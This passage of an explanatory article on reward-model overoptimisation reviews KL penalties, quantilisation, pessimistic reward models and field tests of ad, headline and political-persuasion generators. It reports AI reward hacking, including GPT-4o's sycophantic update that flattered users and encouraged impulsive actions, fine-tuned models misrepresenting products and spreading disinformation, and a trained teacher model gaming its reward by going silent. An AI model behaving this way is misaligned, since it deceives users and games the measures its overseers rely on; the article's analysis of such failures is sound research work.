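With either method, nine of the ten rates rose. The exception is disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even as the posts became more popular. The gains in popularity were modest. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches won 56.3 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's, and Qwen's won only 50.1 per cent, so Qwen misrepresented products more often with almost no gain in sales. The paper's abstract pairs a sales gain from one method with an increase in deception from the other, which makes its figures easy to misread. For Llama, rejection fine-tuning increased misrepresentation by 6 per cent in relative terms, not 14.

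Selection may not explain all of the increases. If 1.66 per cent of posts contain disinformation and such posts win every comparison with an honest one, they make up 3.29 per cent of winners. A perfect imitator could not exceed that rate, but Qwen reached 3.97 per cent. The excess is only about seven posts in 1,024, so it may be chance. Fine-tuning could also have made the model generally less careful. Training a control on randomly chosen versions would show whether it did.

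The audience was a language model, so these results could partly reflect a poor imitation of people. For sales, El and Zou checked this with human participants, who chose the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). At least in that case, training had made the pitches more appealing to people too.

The best-known case outside an experiment is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

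OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. But the software developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including updates to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone and may have caused the problem in combination.

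The results of the pre-release tests point more to a wrong target than to an inaccurate score. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the problem, and users in live comparisons rated the new version well. Those comparisons measured much the same immediate reactions that the new reward had promoted. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users.

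## Methods that limit the drift

If GPT-4o's users really did prefer flattery, only a different measure of success would have prevented the problem. A laboratory has more options when its score doesn't match how readers respond. The usual one is to limit how far the generator moves from its starting point, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early.

### Choosing β and a stopping point

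In the example with the overrated headline E, the firm can't tell from the score where true CTR peaks (2.7 per cent, near $\beta = 1.2$). It has to train generators with several values of $\beta$, or save copies of one generator during training, and test their headlines on readers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best stopping point the "hacking threshold", beyond which optimisation distorts the output without improving the true outcome.

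Finding the threshold takes many readers. To distinguish a true CTR of 2.7 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the firm needs about 100,000 views per generator, roughly the number in six average Upworthy tests. It must also repeat the search whenever it retrains the reward model, because the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores and the errors in them.

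The result can be very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises E's share of the output from 19 to 96 per cent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, had the same difficulty when they trained a language model with a fixed penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the model from learning anything. They instead gave the model a fixed KL budget for each whole conversation and raised it gradually during training.

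Even so, a penalty is much better than none. When Xu and colleagues trained a summarisation model against an ordinary reward model without a penalty, it moved 193 nats from its starting point, and a language model judge preferred its summaries to human ones 7.2 per cent of the time. With a penalty, the model moved 9 nats and the judge preferred its summaries 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25.6 per cent for the imitation model it started from.

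A penalty can also block improvements if the reference model is overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference policy that reached 60 per cent of the best possible performance. Making the reference's actions less varied, without changing the average action, made the KL terms explode and slowed or prevented learning. The same could happen with text. If long training on winners cut the reference's probability of D from 0.1 to one in a million, a model that always wrote D would have a KL divergence from the reference of 13.8 nats instead of 2.3.

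### What a small average divergence allows

The examples with heavy-tailed errors showed that a generator can write a rare text far more often while its average divergence stays small. Raising an output's share from $p$ to $s$, with all the others kept in proportion, costs

$$s\ln\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}$$

Even a budget as small as 0.1 nats allows E to rise from 0.1 to 3.75 per cent of the output. A text that the reference model writes once in a million times could reach 1.2 per cent, about 12,000 times as often. A publisher might tolerate dull headlines on 1.2 per cent of its articles, but probably not defamatory ones.

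A KL limit at least keeps an output's probability at zero if the reference never produces it. Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is a worse constraint. With this constraint, only the outputs that score highest on the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

### The objection to staying close to an imitator

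Language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping a generator close to an imitation model is therefore a weak guarantee that it stays close to the people the model imitates. Suppose the firm's writers would never write headline E, but a model trained on their headlines gives it a probability of 0.001. This mistake adds only 0.001 nats to the imitation loss, so training would hardly correct it. A generator that always writes E is 6.9 nats from the imitation model but infinitely far from the writers.

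Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then switches to whatever earns the most reward. Past data fit both equally well. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the variant has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A generator can therefore adopt the reward-seeking behaviour after such an event and add at most $20\ln 2 = 13.9$ nats in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long it continues. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

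Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained another to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student went silent too. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict after a few silent turns on both sides. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

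A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000 the norm, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations resembles the trained teacher's. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat version in 85 per cent of transcript comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but silence was at least as common. They therefore recommend tracking total divergence instead of divergence per token.

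The theorem describes an idealised learner, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so they did not confirm that the best-rewarded strategies are generally simple. Xu and colleagues' summariser improved at about 9 nats from its starting point, close to the smaller of the teacher's two budgets. A KL penalty can work well on average, but the objection is to relying on it to rule out particular outputs.

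Readers discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One objected that any such constraint stops being useful when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can extrapolate rewards further than behaviour, since a person can sensibly reward a win at chess without being able to find the moves. A third thought that anyone able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The constraint should limit a publisher less than it would limit a laboratory seeking a cure for malaria, because even a much better headline would probably resemble ones the publisher's writers might produce.

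Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each possible next step the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives a step more probability than the demonstrator would, so a generator that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. There is no practical way yet to compute such an imitator.

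### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, which applies a limit to every output instead of to the average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. A quantiliser ranks the outputs by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions.

Dividing the kept probabilities by $q$ makes them sum to one. Every output's new probability $Q(y)$ is therefore at most $\mu(y)/q$. Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm from a misleading headline. Then

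$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\mu(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c]$$

The expected cost grows by a factor of at most $1/q$, even if the cost is unknown. MIRI adds that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. The bound limits each output to $1/q$ times its old probability, so the highest average score comes from giving the top-ranked outputs that maximum until the probabilities sum to one.

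With $q = 0.3$ in the example, the quantiliser keeps all of E (0.1 per cent of the reference distribution), all of D (10 per cent) and almost all of C. After rescaling, E makes up 0.33 per cent of the output, D 33 per cent and C 66 per cent.

| q | Share of E | True CTR | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 3.3% | 1.20 |
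| 0.1 | 1% | 3.97% | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.65% | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.5% | 6.91 |

At $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised generator is about as far from the reference as the quantiliser with $q = 0.3$. However, the KL-penalised generator produces E 19 per cent of the time and has a true CTR of 2.6 per cent. The quantiliser uses only the reward model's ranking, so it would do no worse if the model predicted 80 per cent for E instead of 8. It can still fail if $q$ is too small, as the last row shows.

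Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee. The chosen text is one of $n$ draws, so no text becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, and expected harm grows by a factor of at most $n$. Quantilisation performs better under the same tenfold limit, with a true CTR of 3.97 per cent for $q = 0.1$, against 3.59 for keeping the best of ten drafts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, tests a compromise that chooses at random among several high-scoring candidates, so that no single overestimate decides the result.

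### Where imitation and optimisation meet

A laboratory can build a quantiliser by supervised fine-tuning. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ranked demonstrations by a flawed score and trained a model to imitate the top fraction. A publisher that does this with headlines ranked by measured clicks is imitating the winners, and keeping the best of four resembles setting $q = 0.25$. With a learned score, the publisher can also rank drafts that no reader has seen.

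Carey also derives a guarantee for scores that never underestimate an output. If the score overestimates outputs from the reference distribution by $k$ on average, the quantiliser's true outcome is at least its predicted outcome minus $k/q$. Suppose the firm knows only that $k$ is at most 0.1 percentage points. With $q = 0.3$, the predicted CTR is 3.35 per cent and the guaranteed minimum is 3.02 per cent. With $q = 0.01$, the prediction rises to 4.4 per cent, but $k/q$ could be as much as 10 points, so the guarantee is worthless.

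Real scores also underestimate some outputs, which can hide overestimates in the average. If a score can be up to 1 point too low, the guarantee for $q = 0.3$ drops by a further 2.3 points. Carey proves that if the score can err without limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

He tested the method on versions of two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed reward. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the one-legged robot hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This was unexpected for pinball, the only task where a theoretical guarantee applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the pinball set had 380 demonstrations and its top tenth therefore contained only 38.

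The drawback of quantilisation is that it can't go beyond the reference distribution. If E were a brilliant headline that the reference model wrote once in a million drafts, a quantiliser with $q = 0.3$ would write it about three times in a million. The same limit applies to clickbait, so in the headline project that Sudhir described, this quantiliser could not have raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" above 2.3 per cent. Standard fine-tuning raised it to 43.7 per cent.

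The guarantee depends on the reference. If the reference is an imitation model, Cohen and colleagues' objection still applies, but quantilising can make an output that the imitator wrongly gives a nonzero probability at most $1/q$ times as likely. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. In a sales dialogue of ten messages, quantilising each message separately with $q = 0.3$ could make a particular harmful sequence $1/0.3^{10}$, or about 170,000, times as likely. Quantilising whole dialogues keeps the factor at 3.3 but requires scoring complete conversations.

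### Lowering scores that the data do not support

Instead of restricting the generator, a laboratory can make the reward model pessimistic by lowering its scores where it might overestimate. In the example, cutting E's predicted CTR from 8 to 3 per cent raises the true CTR at $\beta = 0.5$ from 0.64 to 3.69 per cent. But rare outputs are not always bad, and if the correction also lowers D's predicted CTR by 1.5 points, the true CTR reaches only 2.93 per cent.

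Xu and colleagues' method, PET, looks for scores that the reward model can lower without contradicting the human comparisons. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{best-of-}n}\big[r(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y)\big] + c\,L_{\text{RM}}(r)$$

where $L_{\text{RM}}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons and $c$ is its weight. At each step, the generator writes $n$ drafts, and training lowers the score of the current favourite relative to ordinary drafts. Lowering D's score would conflict with the many comparisons that D won, which raises the loss. Almost no comparisons include E, so its score can fall freely.

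Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with one billion parameters. The table shows how often a language model chose the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts over a human summary.

| Drafts per post | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic version does better throughout, although its lead at 128 drafts is only 2.6 points. The ordinary reward model's results were still improving at that point, so it was not yet overoptimised. The retraining must therefore have improved the choice among fairly typical drafts too. The experiment doesn't show what happens at the much larger $n$ where ordinary scores usually fail.

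In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty scored 40.8 per cent, barely above the 40.2 per cent for an ordinary reward with a penalty. Adding a penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the score to 36.0 per cent, so using both protections was too cautious. The pessimistic reward had a larger advantage on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 per cent for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

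In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual responses directly. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a harder maths set and a set of varied reasoning problems. Each cell gives accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

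| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented much of the decline, even on two tests whose problems were not used to train the small network. On those two tests, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Choosing the typical answer probably works for the same reason as low-temperature sampling, so it should work less well for headlines, which have no single right answer.

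Yu and colleagues criticise limits on the whole output distribution as too conservative, because they restrict good departures as well as bad ones. Their own penalty has a milder form of the same problem, since it can penalise an excellent headline for being unfamiliar.

An ensemble is a simpler way to find doubtful scores. The laboratory trains several reward models from different random starts and uses their lowest score, or their average score minus a measure of their disagreement. If five models predict CTRs of 8, 3, 1, 6 and 2 per cent for E, using the lowest score, 1 per cent, removes the problem. But the models learn from the same log and may share its gaps, so all five might overrate very long texts, as in Gao and colleagues' example. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Cohen and colleagues similarly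 would not trust an ensemble of imitators to prevent catastrophes without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

A laboratory that knows which fault to expect can penalise it directly, as Meta did with a length penalty in the ad-text project described in the next section.

### Measuring what the optimiser now prefers

All of these methods use the original log. A laboratory can also show the optimised generator's texts to readers, add the results to the data, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Unlike in the repeated imitation rounds described earlier, the new results correct the score as well as supplying new winners.

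Optimisation makes the score's worst errors easy to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, nearly every headline is E, so the publisher would expect 78 clicks in 1,000 views but get about 6. Once the reward model has learned E's true rate, the next round of optimisation at the same $\beta$ gives a true CTR of 3.69 per cent.

Moving the generator less reveals the error almost as well and loses fewer clicks. At $\beta = 1$, about 190 of the 1,000 views go to E, which gets one click instead of the predicted 15. The overall CTR in that round is 2.6 per cent, about the same as for a generator that imitates the winners. The publisher could therefore start with a strong penalty and relax it after each round in which the score's predictions match the measured clicks.

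One round may not be enough, because a large error can hide smaller ones. Suppose another poor headline is as rare as E and has a predicted CTR of 6 per cent. At $\beta = 0.5$, this headline makes up under 2 per cent of the output in the first round because E crowds it out. Its share rises to 29 per cent after the publisher corrects E's score.

Fresh rounds also do little to correct scores that are too low, because the generator stops writing the texts that receive them. To find a brilliant headline with a low score, the publisher has to keep testing some unusual drafts, which is the opposite of pessimism. Yu and colleagues point out that their penalty reverses a standard exploration method, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations it can't predict. A publisher could use the same prediction error both ways, adding it to the score when choosing drafts for small tests and subtracting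 it when choosing what to publish widely.

Xu and colleagues note that collecting new preferences during training lets a laboratory gather data on good outputs its old dataset missed, but costs more. They describe the practical results as promising. The work they cite mostly concerns preferences between chatbot responses, which a laboratory can buy from raters within hours. Sales or lasting changes of opinion may take weeks to measure, and each round has to wait for the results. The reward model in *Beyond Quality*, which scores ad headlines for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, uses historical click logs, which are cheaper.

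The tests also have to match the conditions in which people will read the texts. Picking a headline at random for each page view would not show whether "shocking" loses its effect once a site uses it constantly, because every reader would see a mixture of old and new styles. The publisher would have to assign some readers to the new generator for several weeks and compare their clicks with those of readers still seeing the old headlines.

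## Comparisons on measured clicks and persuasion

Testing a generator on real readers for weeks is expensive, and few teams have published such a test with an imitation model for comparison. Five studies come close, measuring clicks, visits or changes of opinion among real people, but in each the methods differed in more than their training objective.

### Facebook ads

The largest comparison is Meta's test of AdLlama, the reward-optimised version of its ad-text tool. Jiang and colleagues started from the second imitation model, which has 7 billion parameters, and trained it with PPO against their pairwise reward model. Besides the KL penalty, they used a length penalty, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

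Even so, they ran into overoptimisation. The score kept rising during training, but past a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before that point, they monitored training with a second reward model, fitted to a different part of the data, and asked people to compare a few ads. Like an ensemble, the second model can't expose errors it shares with the first, so they still needed the length penalty and the human check.

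From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. An advertiser typed an ad, saw several suggested rewrites, and could use, edit or ignore them and run up to five versions at once. The outcome was each advertiser's CTR on Facebook's mobile feed, across all the direct-response ads they created during the test. Direct-response ads ask for an immediate action, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

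Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher CTR (p = 0.03), a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, after adjustment for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget and other characteristics. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from under 1 per cent to about 13. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a relative difference of 13 per cent. Chance differences between a few large advertisers may explain why the adjustment halves the effect. Both groups had the same average CTR before the test, but the unadjusted rates give most weight to the advertisers with the most views.

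The effect on the ads that AdLlama wrote could be larger than 6.7 per cent. Only 26 per cent of the advertisers had created an ad with generated text in the months before the test, so the average probably includes many ads written without the tool.

But some of the gain may come from having more ad variations rather than better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations (19.9 each, compared with 16.8) for about the same number of ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so supplying five texts instead of four improves the chance of it finding a good one, even if the texts are no better on average.

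The reward model behind this result was weak. On pairs of ads outside its training data, it scored the ad with the higher measured CTR above the other only about 57 per cent of the time. Noise in the measured CTRs explains some of the misses. If two ads have true CTRs of 3.0 and 3.3 per cent and get 2,000 views each, the better ad has the higher measured CTR only about 71 per cent of the time. If every pair were like this, a model that agreed with the measured ranking 57 per cent of the time would pick the truly better ad in about two pairs out of three.

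Choosing between two such ads by score would add about 0.05 points of CTR over choosing at random, which is a quarter of the difference Meta measured. Optimisation can add more because the generator isn't limited to two existing texts and can combine any features that raise the score.

The choice of control limits what the test can show about training objectives. The imitation model learned from rewrites that were not selected by click rate, while AdLlama also learned from 7 million comparisons of click rates. The 6.7 per cent gain therefore combines the value of having click data with the value of optimising a reward.

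Click data alone could make a large difference. In the four-output example, imitating the winners of random pairs improves on the whole log by half as much as optimising the true CTR does at $\beta = 1$. Meta could have separated the two effects by training a third model to imitate the highest-CTR text in each group of human-written ads, but Jiang and colleagues report no such model.

They also treat CTR as a stand-in for purchases, which are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. They do not report whether purchases rose. They trained on one fixed set of past ads. For later versions, they suggest adding the measured results of generated ads and weighting the score by how likely advertisers are to select each text, since a text that no advertiser selects gets no clicks.

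### Product titles on a shopping platform

A test at Alibaba comes closer to comparing the methods on the same data. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes CTOP, a method for writing product titles in ads on one of the company's shopping platforms. The baseline was each product's existing title, written by a person, usually the merchant.

The researchers first needed varied titles to test. When they sampled more titles from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a high temperature, the titles became repetitive, and the share that beat the human title fell from 41 to 26 per cent. So they built a collection of successful titles and trained the model to imitate the style of a given example. For each of 200,000 products, the model wrote five titles, each based on a different example. About half of the titles written this way beat the human one,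 however many the model wrote per product.

The platform then showed these million titles and the human ones to customers for two weeks, using 5 per cent of its traffic. It ran an identical second test in parallel to see which results would repeat. From the results, the researchers trained several models:

- The imitation model learned to write the title with the highest CTR for each product, among those that beat the human title.
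- The DPO model learned from 500,000 pairs. The winner in each pair was a generated title that had beaten the human one, and the loser was the human title.
- CTOP used the same pairs but gave each a weight. A pair counted for more if the generated title had a larger lead, and for half as much if the parallel test did not confirm the order.

Each model wrote one title for each of a million new products, and the platform tested these titles against the human ones for another two weeks.

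| Method | Products where it beat the human title | CTR compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| One title in the style of an example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Imitation of the top winner | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO, weighted by confidence | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO, weighted by confidence and lead (CTOP) | 60.2% | +4.76% |

With a million products, chance would usually move the figures in the middle column by at most about a tenth of a point, so the ranking of the methods by products won is secure for these particular models. However, the paper gives no intervals for the CTR figures and reports only one version of each model.

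Most of CTOP's CTR gain over DPO came from weighting pairs by the size of the lead. The confidence weight added 0.31 points, and the lead weight added a further 0.97. Jung and An found that using the size of a win improved their headline scores only slightly, but they measured how often a model ranked pairs correctly. Large wins matter more for the average CTR than for the number of comparisons won.

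Imitation and DPO used different records from the same live test. Imitation kept only the title with the highest CTR for each product, at most 200,000 in total, while DPO used all 500,000 winning titles. Choosing the highest CTR also selects for luck, particularly when many products have few views. The researchers didn't try imitating all the winners, with or without CTOP's weights, so some of DPO's lead may come from using more data and depending less on extreme results.

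The models may also have had different starting points. DPO training began from a model already fine-tuned on 100,000 of the generated titles, and the paper describes this step only for the DPO models.

Every training pair in this experiment matched a winning generated title with a losing human one. About half a million generated titles lost to the human title, but no model trained on them as losers. DPO therefore could not distinguish what made a generated title succeed from what generated titles had in common. Suppose 60 per cent of generated titles put a selling point in square brackets, among winners and losers alike, and 10 per cent of human titles did. Only the generated title would have brackets in 0.60 × 0.90 = 54 per cent of pairs, and only the human title in 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent. Since the generated title wins every pair, the title with brackets would win 54 of the 58 pairs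 in every 100 where only one title had them. Comparing the winning generated titles with the losing ones would have shown that brackets made no difference.

DPO did not help in an earlier run with 50,000 pairs, where the trained model beat the human title for only 42.1 per cent of products, about the same as a simple prompt. The researchers attribute this to noisy labels, which halve the gain from imitation when one label in four is wrong. In a separate check, models trained on pairs with at most 100 views correctly ranked 52.3 per cent of well-measured pairs, compared with 57.6 per cent for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views. But the later DPO model, trained on ten times as many pairs, won 56.0 per cent without any correction for noise, so the amount of data probably mattered at least as much as the weighting.

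The gain shrank when the platform began to use CTOP's titles for all its traffic in late 2024. CTR rose by 1.11 per cent over the human titles, less than a quarter of the rise in the two-week test, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference. Possible reasons are that the full launch covered various kinds of ad placement and that customers had got used to the new style.

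### Using a score to choose between drafts

Alibaba's researchers chose DPO because their click data seemed too delayed and noisy to fit a separate reward model. An organisation can also fit a reward model but use it only to pick the best of several drafts, without training the generator on it.

*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of this method at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor emails its users individual posts and had always used the first few words of the post as the subject line. ChatGPT wrote more informative subject lines, but they got fewer clicks. For one post, the original subject line was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", had 56 per cent of the original's click-through rate, perhaps because it looked like marketing.

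Zeng and colleagues emailed each post to some users with the old subject line and to others with one written by ChatGPT. They kept posts with at least 300 emails where one line's click-through rate was more than 10 per cent better, which gave about 50,000 comparisons. ChatGPT's line had the higher rate in 40 per cent of them. A small GPT-3 model trained on these results identified the better line 66.85 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 without this training. A larger GPT-3 model did no better than the small one.

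Zeng and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate the winning lines, and the results were consistent with the demonstrator ceiling. Sixty per cent of the winning lines came from the old method, and the imitator reproduced the old line exactly for about 61 per cent of test posts. The reward model scored the imitator's line at least as highly as the old one in 84 per cent of cases, but in most of these the two lines were identical. Only about 24 per cent of posts got a different line with an equal or better score. They saw no meaningful improvement over ChatGPT and never tested the imitator on users.

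Instead, they used the reward model to choose between the old line and ChatGPT's for each post. The table shows the change in visits to the site compared with always using the old line.

| Subject line | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing freely | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, told to extract the most interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
| Same prompt, with the reward model choosing between this line and the old one | +1% |

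The reward model helped mainly by rejecting ChatGPT's lines. On the test comparisons, it chose ChatGPT's line only about 22 per cent of the time and was right in two thirds of those cases. This is a cautious way to use an imperfect score, since the old line was always available and many mistakes only meant keeping it. Generating more drafts was less successful. The best of five ChatGPT lines scored 42 per cent higher than a single one, but choosing among three or five drafts did not clearly improve results with users. Zeng and colleagues suspect noise in that experiment, although a higher score without a matching rise in visits could also be an early sign of overoptimisation.

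### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model in the same way to choose replies in conversations. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a language model that argued for a set position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

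The experiment compared both methods on two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For imitation, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. For the reward model, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They also tested each Llama model with both methods combined and with neither.

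Averaged over both model sizes, the reward model added 2.32 points of opinion change (p < 0.001). Imitation added 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). A rough 95 per cent interval rules out a gain from imitation much above 0.7 points. Combining the methods showed no sign of helping or hurting.

The reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain across both model sizes was smaller, so the 405-billion-parameter model probably gained less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), the version published in *Science*, reports that training for persuasion increased the effect by at most 51 per cent, which is consistent with the smaller model's rise.

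The reward model did much less for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it made no detectable difference (−0.08 points). In another, with GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o, it chose from 20 replies and added 0.80 points. The average across both was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. They could not test imitation on these models because they could not fine-tune most of them in the same way.

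Three differences besides the objective favoured the reward model:

- It learned from about six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones.
- The judge was GPT-4o, a far more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter one whose replies it chose.
- It needed 12 drafts for every reply, while the imitation model wrote one. By the usual formula for best-of-$n$, choosing from 12 drafts moves each reply up to 1.6 nats from the original model, or about 11 nats over seven replies.

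Good examples to imitate are also harder to pick out from conversations than from headlines. Thousands of people see each headline, but each conversation has one participant and one result. A mediocre argument may move someone with no firm view by 30 points, and an excellent one may not move a committed opponent at all. Picking the conversations with the largest changes therefore partly picks people who were easy to persuade. The reward model was trained on the same noisy results, but it could average over many more of them and take account of what each person had said.

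Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among replies written by the original model, rather than to train a generator. This limits drift. The experiment supports using a learned score to choose replies, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning on that score would have gained more or led to overoptimisation. All the drafts followed the same instructions, and they expect that the reward model could have done better by choosing among replies written under different ones.

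Changing the instructions was about as effective as using the reward model. Across the experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This figure and the reward model's come from different mixtures of models, but a publisher could try the instruction first at almost no cost.

### What happened to accuracy

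Hackenburg and colleagues also used GPT-4o to extract the factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. The ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

With the two Llama models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. A firm that cared about accuracy as well as persuasion might therefore prefer the imitation model, even though it barely changed opinions. The gain in accuracy differs from El and Zou's results with simulated audiences, where imitating the more popular messages usually increased misrepresentation and disinformation. Many of the earlier conversations were by GPT-4o, and the Llama models may have picked up more accurate claims from them.

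Falsehood itself does not seem to have made the replies persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 405-billion-parameter model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its effect on opinion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute much of the persuasion to the number of claims. The reward model selected for replies with more claims, adding 1.15 per conversation. In a comparison of different instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. At that rate, the additional claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point effect on opinion, so it must also have selected for something else.

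The reward model predicted opinion immediately after the conversation, which may not be the outcome a campaign wants. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The one-month follow-up did not cover replies chosen by the reward model.

### Preference training after imitation

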